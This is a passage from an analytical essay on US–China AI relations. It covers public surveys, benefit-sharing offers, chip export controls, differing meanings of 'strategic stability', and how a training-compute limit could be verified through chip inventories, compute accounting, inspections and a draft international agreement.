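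Other experiments are less directly relevant. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 people from an online chat group estimated the chances of four kinds of US–China cooperation. About half of them first imagined being an American president whose advisers had just reported a Chinese breakthrough. The author tentatively concluded that imagining this scenario raised the estimates, but so few volunteers provide only weak evidence. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* tested messages about a threat from China, though not about AI. Republicans and Democrats changed their foreign policy views in parallel, whoever delivered the message. Warnings about China may therefore affect voters in both parties, which would make it harder for either party to argue for restraint later.

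None of these experiments tested whether the Chinese public or Chinese officials believe an American promise to share. Surveys give some idea of what each public might accept. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37 per cent of 2,000 Americans gave US leadership in AI the highest score for importance. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that fear of a Chinese lead comes from general attitudes to China. If so, a hopeful message about AI would do little to reduce that fear.

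In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 43 per cent of respondents said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, including 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats. But the question did not ask what people would give up for that lead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports on an April 2026 survey in which most American voters chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. A president who wanted to slow down might therefore have more support than politicians' language suggests.

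He would first have to deal with a widespread belief that America is already losing, because voters who think their country is behind may see a pause as giving up. In a Pew Research Center survey, three times as many Americans said China was ahead as said the United States was, although many were unsure. Most tests of the leading models suggest that the United States is ahead.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* of students at elite Chinese universities found that they leaned towards seeing cooperation with the United States as necessary for safe AI, although about 26 per cent thought AI would develop safely without it. The students also ranked misaligned AI as the least likely cause of human extinction on a list that included nuclear war and pandemics. Future officials among them might welcome cooperation but be unwilling to give up much for it.

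### When sharing costs something

Benefit sharing means giving other countries access to AI systems, compute or the income from them. It can turn a promise into a costly signal, but how much it signals depends on who can end it. The main forms differ as follows when the United States is the one sharing:

| What China receives | Who can cut it off | What China keeps afterwards | Main danger for the United States |
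|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | The American company or its government | The answers it has already received | China trains its own models on the answers |
| A copy of the model | Nobody | The whole model | China removes the safeguards or builds on the model |
| Use of American compute over the internet | The owner of the data centre | Any models it has trained | China trains stronger rivals to American models |
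| A share of the income | Whoever makes the payments | The money | China spends the money on AI |

If Washington can stop sharing the benefits of AI at any time, sharing them is safe for the United States but proves little about its intentions. A government that planned to dominate China could share them for as long as doing so was useful. Giving China a copy of a model is far more convincing because the United States cannot take it back, but for the same reason it is dangerous if China turns out to be hostile.

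Even a permanent gift does not always show good intentions, since the giver may profit from it. Fudan University's researchers observe that developers worldwide build products on China's openly published models, which may also spread Chinese software tools and cloud services. China would therefore have a good reason to keep publishing them even if it wanted to lead the world in AI. To reassure Washington, Beijing would have to share something that a country with that ambition would rather keep to itself.

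The conditions attached to an offer can also make China distrust it. By May 2026, Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, but required the chips to pass through the United States for testing. According to the Fudan researchers, this raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access. Offering China access to an American model over the internet would raise similar fears, because the American company could read Chinese users' questions or secretly change the answers.

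### How one offer might work

Suppose Washington offers Chinese hospitals, universities and companies access to each American frontier model three months after its release. In return, China agrees not to train any model with more than a fixed amount of compute and lets foreign inspectors check. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Most of the more technical ways to check what chips are doing would take years to develop.

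An offer to give China access to American models after a delay is useful to China only if the delay is short enough. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, so a year-old American model would usually be worse than the best Chinese one. With a three-month delay, China could use models about four months ahead of its own.

That gain would grow if China kept to the agreement. Suppose American models improved at a steady pace for a year while Chinese ones stood still. China's own models would be 19 months behind the frontier, but the American models it could use would still be three months behind. Losing access would set China back by 16 months instead of four. In practice, Chinese developers would find ways to do more with the compute they were allowed, so the gap would be smaller. But China would still become more dependent on Washington each month it complied.

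Beijing would surely notice this, and also that a hostile United States would gladly make the same offer. A hostile United States could use the offer to stop China's most advanced training while giving up little, then cut off access when China was furthest behind. Beijing would therefore learn almost nothing about American intentions from the offer.

Two changes would make the promise more convincing. First, the United States could accept the same training limit and inspectors as China. A government that planned to use the pause to pull ahead would not want either. American models would also improve more slowly, so China would become dependent on them more slowly. Second, Washington could place copies of the shared models in a data centre in a third country. If the United States ended access without showing that China had broken the agreement, the host would keep the existing models running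 for Chinese users, though Washington could still refuse to supply new ones.

The copies would be a tempting target for spies. Scher and Thiergart think strong security could help keep a model inside a closely monitored data centre, but warn that today's AI chips may not withstand attacks by a determined, well-funded state. The delay would limit the damage, because a stolen model would be at least three months old. Chinese developers could also learn from the models by distillation, without stealing anything. American companies could limit how many questions each user asks, but strict limits would make the models much less useful to honest users such as hospitals and universities.

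The two countries could test the arrangement with one older model for a few months before agreeing to more, so that each risks little at any one time. Each would also learn something about the other's intentions, since China would be reluctant to admit inspectors if it were still training in secret, and the United States would be reluctant to allow a copy beyond its control if it wanted dominance. But neither the copy nor the inspectors would reassure China if it expected American AI to bring a decisive advantage within months, because losing an old model would matter much less to it than that advantage.

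### Promises to other countries, and gifts to a rival

Critics can fairly call much of this talk propaganda aimed at third countries. Washington and Beijing compete for customers and allies, and both present their own AI as the kind that will help the rest of the world. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, suggests why Beijing's appeal to the UN may be well received abroad. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference.

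A promise aimed at Brazil can still be sincere. If China agrees to train engineers or provide computing there and fails to do so, Brazilians will notice and China's reputation will suffer. But keeping the promise would mainly show that China is a reliable partner to countries that do not threaten it. It would be weak evidence of how China would treat the United States after gaining an advantage over it. American AI exports to friendly countries are similarly weak evidence of how the United States would treat China. Either government would give much better evidence of how it would treat its main rival by including that rival in its offer.

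The other objection is that sharing makes the rival stronger. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said after the May summit that it would be "dumb" to sell the most advanced technology to "a country that could reverse engineer it and leapfrog it". He was talking about chips, but the argument applies at least as well to models. Sharing income can also strengthen the rival, because a government that receives money for hospitals can move its own health budget to data centres.

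Joint research on AI safety is less risky than some other kinds of help. Rendall and colleagues think it might succeed even if attempts to limit AI fail, because whoever first built superintelligence would be more likely to know how to control it. The United States would benefit if a Chinese laboratory avoided an accident, even if relations were terrible. But an aggressive United States would also want to prevent that accident, so Beijing would learn less about American intentions from safety research than from riskier kinds of sharing.

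## How each side reads the other's chip controls and AI programmes

American companies lose sales when Washington restricts exports of AI chips, so Beijing has reason to take the restrictions more seriously than speeches about shared benefits. It is less clear what they reveal about American intentions, because Washington would restrict exports whether it wanted only to keep advanced chips from China's armed forces or to hold back China's whole economy. American officials face the same difficulty in interpreting China's mineral controls and military AI projects.

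### Washington's chip controls

In 2019 the United States stopped the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines. It banned exports of high-end Nvidia chips in October 2022 and restricted more of ASML's machines a year later, as Asia Times recounts. In December 2025 the Trump administration partly reversed course by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, and by the end of May 2026 it had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Some of the buyers were on the Pentagon's list of companies that allegedly support China's military. Approvals on this scale make it unlikely that the US government is determined to stop Chinese AI.

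The rule of 16 November 2026 tightened the controls again. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them in foreign data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control office, had advised that its rules did not cover such rentals because the data centre ships nothing to the customer, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Under the new rule, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to give Chinese companies access to American computing power above a set limit. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the US government sees a high risk of smuggling.

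BIS (2026) said the rule restricting remote access to advanced semiconductors would stop companies from getting around existing restrictions and prevent uses of American technology that threaten national security. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries. The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

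The rule's details give each reading some support. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 chips or more, so a threshold of 750, even counted across linked data centres, affects many users far from the frontier. But the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, which would be odd if the aim were to damage the whole Chinese economy. The rule could still severely affect Chinese AI. The Institute for Progress had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would be rented abroad by the end of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

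The rule's timing and authorship probably made Beijing more suspicious. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Scott Bessent, who runs the Treasury and leads the American side in the AI talks, pushed it through, according to a Politico report cited in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the talks and the controls are part of a single policy.

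Another explanation is that political infighting in Washington produced the rule. Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls, had resigned over a scandal. He returned to his job with Trump's help a week after the rule came out. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times that domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles" were driving American policy. If he is right, the rule is weaker evidence of a plan to contain China, but Beijing would also have to expect that more infighting could produce another rule.

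### Copied models and restricted models

American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying US models on an industrial scale, mainly by distillation. On 21 July 2026 Bessent said the administration was finding evidence that Chinese models had been built on American ones, and that Washington did not condone the theft of intellectual property. Five days later, a Global Times commentary quoted by Asia Times attributed American alarm to competition. It argued that "The United States' panic makes sense" because Chinese models that few Americans had heard of two years earlier were now rivalling the best from Anthropic and OpenAI.

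There is good evidence that Chinese researchers copy from American AI models, but much less that copying explains China's progress. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that military researchers had trained AI systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, a practice known as distillation, according to The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*. This finding makes distillation a security concern as well as a commercial one, but it does not show how much the leading Chinese companies depend on the practice. American companies disagree about whether distillation is wrong, and Meta has defended it.

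Limits on who may use American models can also be read in several ways. In June 2026 foreigners lost access to certain Anthropic models. The suspension covered foreigners in general, so it is weak evidence of a plan against China in particular, and there are good reasons to restrict a model that could help attackers. But the suspension also makes distillation harder, and Beijing already feared that American companies would build powerful cyber tools and keep them from China.

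### China's minerals and domestic chips

China has also used export controls. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, satellites and military equipment. The ban was retaliation for the Biden administration's chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, so Americans had reason to see the ban as a threat to their chip industry and armed forces.

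Beijing suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of the trade truce. It extended the suspension on 24 November 2026, eight days after the American rule on remote access. Letting the suspension lapse would have been an easy way to retaliate, so the extension is some evidence of restraint. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told reporters that Beijing wanted to uphold the presidents' consensus and was being patient because American agencies had "different practices".

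But the extension lasts only until 27 January 2027, so China can keep the threat alive while giving up little. Rare-earth shipments also remain far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat quoted there, said China had learned to fulfil its promises step by step. China may see this as sensible insurance against new American controls, while an American negotiator still waiting for the minerals may see it as bad faith.

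China's effort to make its own AI chips is similarly ambiguous. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) present it as a response to American restrictions, and say that chips from Huawei and Cambricon can already do much of the work of running existing models. One of them, Xiang Ligang, admitted that the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last "for quite some time", because large training clusters are expensive, and said that China still lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on China's latest five-year plan argued that the state can do little more to speed up the research. American controls may therefore increase Beijing's desire for independence much faster than its ability to achieve it.

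To some Americans, the same effort looks like preparation for a race. Johnson (2025), a researcher at the Jamestown Foundation, argued that Beijing wants self-reliance partly to open a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI, as a national capability. The introduction to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* disputes his evidence. The Chinese term he took to mean AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", and much of what he cited fits that meaning better. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, likewise said in June 2026 that China's advantage came from its factories and many uses for AI, and had never depended on building the largest model. An American official could therefore mistake a Chinese plan meant mainly to automate factories for a bid for superhuman AI.

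Chinese observers may overstate American ambitions in turn. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di portrays the American programme as an almost religious search for "the singularity", the moment when machines surpass people, combined with a fear that China will get there first. That describes some people in Silicon Valley fairly well, but the American government also wants ordinary exports and military equipment.

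### When a company looks like a government

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London-based laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The following year it beat Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China, at an event billed as a chance to "explore the mysteries of Go", according to Lawfare, an American website on law and national security.

In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 doctoral dissertation at Columbia University, Wenquan Xiao found that some Chinese military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power. In a passage quoted by Patell and Guest, Xiao writes that they treated what private firms could do as "an extension of state capabilities". According to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA),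 took AlphaGo's victory and AI's success at poker as proof that AI could be used in war games. A DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II later inspired a Chinese war game, AlphaWar.

These researchers do not speak for China's leaders, and they may have stressed the foreign threat to win support for their own projects. But the link they drew has since become easier to defend. Patell and Guest point out that in 2025 the Pentagon made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They add that even if American companies had only weak ties to the government, rivals might believe the ties were close. A new American model could therefore alarm Beijing even if Washington had nothing to do with it, and assurances about government policy alone might not help.

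Americans view Chinese companies in much the same way, with considerable evidence. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* examined 338 suppliers of AI-related goods and services to the PLA. Nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership, and these firms won 764 contracts, more than any other group of suppliers. A Reuters analysis described in The Decoder's *Reuters* found that the PLA was using models from DeepSeek and Alibaba in projects such as drone swarms that recognise targets by themselves.

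Jiang (2025) reported in *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use* that China's defence ministry had rejected an earlier American claim that DeepSeek was helping the military, calling it "slander and smear". The denial and the Reuters findings could both be true. DeepSeek publishes its models, so the PLA can use them without the company's help, just as it could use an openly published American model.

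The PLA is open about wanting AI. According to RAND (2026), integrating AI into military operations is one of Xi's top priorities, meant to help the PLA reach its goal of matching or surpassing the American military by mid-century. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 for systems used in command, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. These requests show what the PLA wants, but not whether the systems work. They also cannot show whether China hopes to dominate or fears falling behind, since it would want many of the same systems in either case.

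### Two meanings of "strategic stability"

The two governments can use the same words and still disagree about which conduct those words allow. In Beijing in May 2026, both endorsed "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares what each meant by it.

In Washington, the phrase often means reducing the risks between rival powers. The White House said the relationship would rest on "fairness and reciprocity" and called two new boards, for trade and investment, the cornerstone of the agreement. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the phrase had a much wider meaning, which included keeping competition within "proper limits" and respecting each country's path of development and China's "core interests". In its account, Beijing called Taiwan the most important issue in the relationship, while the White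 House did not mention Taiwan in its fact sheet.

This difference matters for the November chip rule. The trade board appears to cover only "non-sensitive goods", which Liu takes to exclude advanced chips and AI. An American official could therefore tighten chip controls without believing he had broken a promise. But if stability means respecting China's development, the rule is a breach, which may be why both Chinese ministries said it went against what the leaders had agreed.

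According to HeadTopics, China's foreign ministry said after the Shenzhen meeting that the two sides would draw up an action plan for strategic stability, but gave no details. They could use the plan to specify whether "strategic stability" covers export controls. That would prevent some accusations of bad faith, but they might be unable to agree on an answer, since the term's vagueness allowed both governments to accept it.

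### Do the controls bring China to the table?

Supporters of chip controls argue that China will negotiate seriously only while it is behind. Beijing became more interested in common rules after Anthropic's Mythos showed what American models could do, and Bessent has doubted that the two sides would be talking if China were ahead. Controls help preserve the American lead. According to Global Times, CNBC reported in November that tighter access to chips, together with limits on distillation, could widen the gap between the best American and Chinese models through 2027.

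The opposing view is that controls convince China that the talks are a way to contain it. Chen Xia, the Shandong columnist, predicted before the September summit that Washington would not compromise on export controls and that its containment strategy would become more obvious after the midterms. The new rule came about two weeks after the vote. Some American arguments for the talks may also increase Chinese suspicion. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials valued the talks for insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read that might be less willing to share test results.

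The trust dilemma shows how both effects could operate at once. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs, China should hold back if it is at least 33 per cent sure that the United States will too. Suppose controls cut China's payoff from 3 to 2 if it races alone and from 1 to 0.5 if both race. China would then need to be only 14 per cent sure. But if it expected the controls to continue after an agreement, so that mutual restraint was worth 2.5 to it instead of 5, it would need to be 50 per cent sure. And if each new control made American restraint seem less likely, China might not be even 14 per cent sure. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that controls are much more useful for bargaining if Washington is willing to relax them in return for something.

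The record so far does not settle the dispute. China agreed to the talks in May 2026, when the United States was well ahead but was also approving hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese buyers. That fits the claim that a US lead makes China willing to talk, but not the claim that tighter controls do. China also went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting after the November rule, but it had other reasons to stay calm, including a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027. Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University told reporters that Beijing's aim was simply to "keep dragging things out and keep talking".

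What China does in the AI talks would be better evidence than whether it attends them:

| If Washington... | Controls give leverage if China... | Controls look like containment if China... |
|---|---|---|
| tightens controls again | offers more on AI safety to get relief | cancels sessions or stops sharing technical information |
| relaxes controls without asking for anything | loses interest in limits on AI | shares more about its tests and accidents |
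| offers to relax one control in return for a limit on AI | bargains over the terms | refuses because it expects Washington to restore the control later |

The last offer would probably be the most informative, and it could start small. Washington might let Chinese companies rent a fixed number of chips abroad if Beijing required its developers to report serious AI accidents through the incident channel.

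## Checking compliance without giving away secrets

Washington could check a limit on the American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because large rentals now need an American licence. It would need China's help to check a limit on training inside China, and giving that help might seriously harm China. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem, which they call the transparency–security trade-off, is the main reason rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons. An inspected state has to reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but what it reveals may also help its rival attack or overtake it.

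One of their cases is Iraq before the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but inspectors could only have confirmed this by searching Saddam Hussein's palaces and questioning the office that both concealed the programmes and ran his personal security. At the time, the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. He obstructed the inspectors to protect himself, and American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons.

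Coe and Vaynman describe secrets like these as "colocated" with whatever an agreement limits. In AI, the colocated secrets are very valuable. The best proof that a company has not trained a forbidden model would be a full record of what its chips have done, but that record would include the company's methods and data. The chips also hold the weights of the company's models, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run them. Barnett puts the weights of the top openly published models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so an inspector could steal a model of that size far more easily than a missile.

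### How much checking is enough

Coe and Vaynman's model has one state that promises not to arm and another that watches it. The watched state can still try to arm in secret. In any given period:

- *λ* is the chance that the secret attempt succeeds.
- *τ* is the chance that the watcher notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- *S* is what the two states save by having a deal, all of which the watcher could offer as a reward for compliance.
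- *G* is what the cheat gains by succeeding, compared with being caught and punished.
- *k* is the cost of the attempt.

Leaving out a small discount for delay, the watched state will keep its promise if

(*λ* + *τ* × (1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*.

The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. In an invented example, let *S* be 10, *G* be 40 and *k* be 1. If a secret training project has a 20 per cent chance of success, the watcher must have at least a 63 per cent chance of noticing it. If the project has only a 10 per cent chance of success, a 22 per cent chance of noticing it is enough. Anything that slows a cheat, such as a shortage of chips, therefore reduces the need for inspectors.

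The model assumes the watcher learns at once if the attempt succeeds, because states usually want rivals to know about a new weapon. A state that had secretly trained a powerful AI system might prefer to use it quietly, for example to speed up its research. The watcher would then need a better chance of noticing the project than the formula gives.

The watched state can also accept only so much monitoring before the watcher learns enough that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If the watcher needs more monitoring than the watched state can safely allow, they cannot reach an agreement. But in the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, however great the temptation to cheat. During the INF Treaty negotiations, the Americans moved towards this kind of inspection by devising a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving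 a factory was of a banned type, without revealing how the permitted missiles worked.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq, the Cold War and the great powers between the world wars. They chose these cases themselves, but the arms races involved account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The interwar cases are the most useful for AI. Governments limited battleships without inspectors, because spies could easily see ships that large being built. They failed to limit military aircraft, partly because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. A large data centre is as hard to hide as a battleship, but its chips can switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model without outsiders being able to tell.

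### Agreements that need few inspectors

An incident channel can work without inspectors because *G*, the gain from cheating, is small. Shared testing methods need even less checking, since each country can try them on its own models. If the two countries agreed not to attack each other's hospitals with AI, the victim would probably notice a violation, though it might struggle to prove who was responsible.

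An inspector could confirm that humans control a country's nuclear weapons only by studying its nuclear command system, which is among its most closely guarded secrets. Biden and Xi committed to human control anyway, presumably because neither saw much to gain from letting a machine decide.

A rule that developers must test models before release would require more verification, because each government would want to know that the other had tested the right model and reported the results honestly. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. The country that owns the model could then keep its weights secret, and the other could do the same with its test questions. Nvidia's chips already have a feature of this kind, but it may not be secure against a determined government. Even a perfectly secure test would be of limited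 use while researchers are unsure how to measure many of the dangers.

### A training limit, step by step

Limits on training are much harder to check. Suppose the two countries agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. At that speed, a secret project with 10,000 H100s would need nearly four months to reach the limit, and one with 1,000 would need more than three years.

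Each country would begin by giving the other a list of its data centres and the chips in each. This requires no new technology, but the list would show a rival how much compute the country has and which sites to attack in a war. A country that wanted to cheat could leave some chips off. The other side could look for gaps by comparing the list with sales records and factory output, which is feasible because few companies make the parts. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors. This would work less well for smuggled chips, which leave few records, and for chips that China makes itself.

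Inspectors would then count the chips and install cameras, which requires no new technology either. They would see the layout of each building and the equipment inside. A cheat might move the same chips from site to site ahead of the inspectors, so they would need to record serial numbers and check that the cameras had recorded every delivery.

Chips might one day report their location. A chip would answer signals from several servers around the world, and its response times would show roughly where it was. This would reveal less than an on-site inspection. But each chip would have to prove its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent this.

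### What the chips are doing

Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they still need to find out whether anyone is using them to train a forbidden model. They could do this by "compute accounting", which works much like a financial audit. The data centre keeps a record of its work, and inspectors check the record and add up the unexplained hours. The site passes if those hours are too few to train a forbidden model.

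Large data centres need very accurate records. If records accounted for 95 per cent of four months' work at a data centre with 10,000 H100s, the unexplained compute would be only about a twentieth of the amount needed to reach the ceiling. The same 5 per cent gap at a data centre with 200,000 H100s would be enough to train a forbidden model.

Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to check the records:

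| Method | What a rival might learn | How a cheat might defeat it | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a sample of the recorded work on computers that both sides trust | The code and data, if those computers leak | Design code or data to pass the check | No. The two sides would first have to build computers they both trust |
| Measure the chips' power use and similar signals | Roughly how busy the chips are | Hide a small project within the margin of error | No. The sensors and the analysis need more work |
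| Intercept the data that passes between chips | Potentially the code and data of everything they run | Tamper with the device or disguise the work | No, though engineers could fit some versions to existing chips |
| Have each chip keep a log of its own activity | Potentially everything the chip does | Exploit a security flaw, perhaps one left by a supplier | Partly. Insecure chips might need replacing |
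| Slow the connections between groups of chips | Very little | Add hidden cables or find ways to train with less communication | Nearly. It needs small changes to existing equipment |

The last method works because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer questions send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. These chips could still serve customers but would be of little use in a large training project. Inspectors would have to examine the cables but would not need to see any code.

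Another design would place a secure processor next to each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the work its owner has declared. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. The processor could in principle report a violation without revealing anything else, as the sensor did for missiles.

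### Secret sites and suspicions

None of these methods would work on a data centre that inspectors did not know about. Governments would have to use satellites, electricity records and spies to look for secret sites. They could also interview staff and offer protection to whistleblowers. All of this is possible now, and governments can use satellites and spies without the other country's permission.

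The chance of finding a hidden site depends largely on its size. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s would be easy to find and one with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A ceiling of 10²⁶ is therefore fairly safe against a single hidden site, because one small enough to escape notice would take years to reach it. But ten hidden sites with 1,000 chips each could reach it in four months if they managed to train one model together.

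The search would also be easier in the United States than in China. Coe and Vaynman found that the Americans felt at a disadvantage in the Cold War because their society was so open, and therefore pressed for inspections that the Soviet Union resisted. China can learn about many American data centres from company announcements and local newspapers, so the United States would probably need inspections more than China would.

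If one side found something suspicious, it would want to inspect the site. Scher and colleagues propose "challenge inspections", borrowed from the treaty that bans chemical weapons. They suggest inspectors should be able to reach any declared group of chips within 12 hours of an international airport. A cheat could delete files in that time but would find it much harder to remove 10,000 chips. The inspectors might also see things that have nothing to do with AI, especially at a military base.

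A country might refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that the other side could treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as happens in nuclear inspections. The United States made this inference about Iraq and was wrong, because Iraq had refused for a different reason. The two governments could reduce the risk of such a mistake by agreeing in advance on what a country may offer instead, such as a visit by inspectors from a third country or a device that checks only the chips. Third-country inspectors would help only if both sides trusted them, which may be hard to achieve because the CIA reportedly infiltrated the international teams in Iraq.

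### How the layers support one another

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think a full version of any one layer could be enough, so a cheat who defeated one would still have to get past the others.

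If three layers each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a cheat, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 88 per cent. In practice some failures would be related. A small, loyal team could keep a secret from both whistleblower programmes and interviewers, and a dishonest chip supplier might undermine more than one technical layer. The most useful combinations are probably those that mix human and technical layers. For example, a sensor might detect a project that no engineer was willing to report, and an engineer might notice that someone had tampered with the sensor.

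A cheating state would also look for the weakest part of the system. Perfect monitoring of declared data centres achieves little if nobody is looking for secret ones. The state could even split a forbidden project between a hidden site and the unexplained hours at a declared one. Inspectors would therefore have to add up their uncertainty across the whole country instead of passing each site separately.

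Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, but they checked its findings in 18 expert interviews. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an early agreement because they think inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology.

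That difference matters because access exposes secrets. Baker and colleagues would use technology to keep the checks discreet, but this means waiting until the technology is ready. Scher and Thiergart's approach could start sooner, but the two governments would have to let each other see much more. They also disagree somewhat about power readings. Scher and Thiergart doubt that these could reveal what kind of work a deceptive state was doing, while Baker and colleagues would use them mainly to estimate the chips' total work.

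Progress seems to have been slow. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could resist a state that feared being caught. More than a year later, they knew of no significant progress and thought the estimate still applied. In August 2026, Barnett wrote that monitoring tools still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend heavily on inspectors inside the data centres.

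### A draft agreement

Scher and colleagues' November 2025 draft, on which Barnett based his limit on training, shows how far such inspections might go. Scher and colleagues, including Barnett, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, as do the researchers who wrote the 2024 survey of mechanisms. Scher's group believes that superintelligence built with today's methods could plausibly lead to human extinction, and wants to prevent anyone from building it until researchers know how to control it, perhaps for decades.

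The draft sets limits according to how much compute a developer uses to train a model:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the training in advance and may monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

These limits are very low. Grok 4 used about 500 times as much training compute as the upper limit allows, and 50 to 100 models had passed that limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody can say in advance how much training would make a model dangerous, and because better methods will make models trained within the limits more capable.

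Governments would have 120 days to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals but many universities and companies. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. If inspectors could not tell what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

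The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, more efficient chips and ways of training a model across many small sites. Officials would interview researchers and track where they worked. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the governing council, which would decide by consensus. The council would have to approve challenge inspections, so either country might be able to block an inspection of its own sites.

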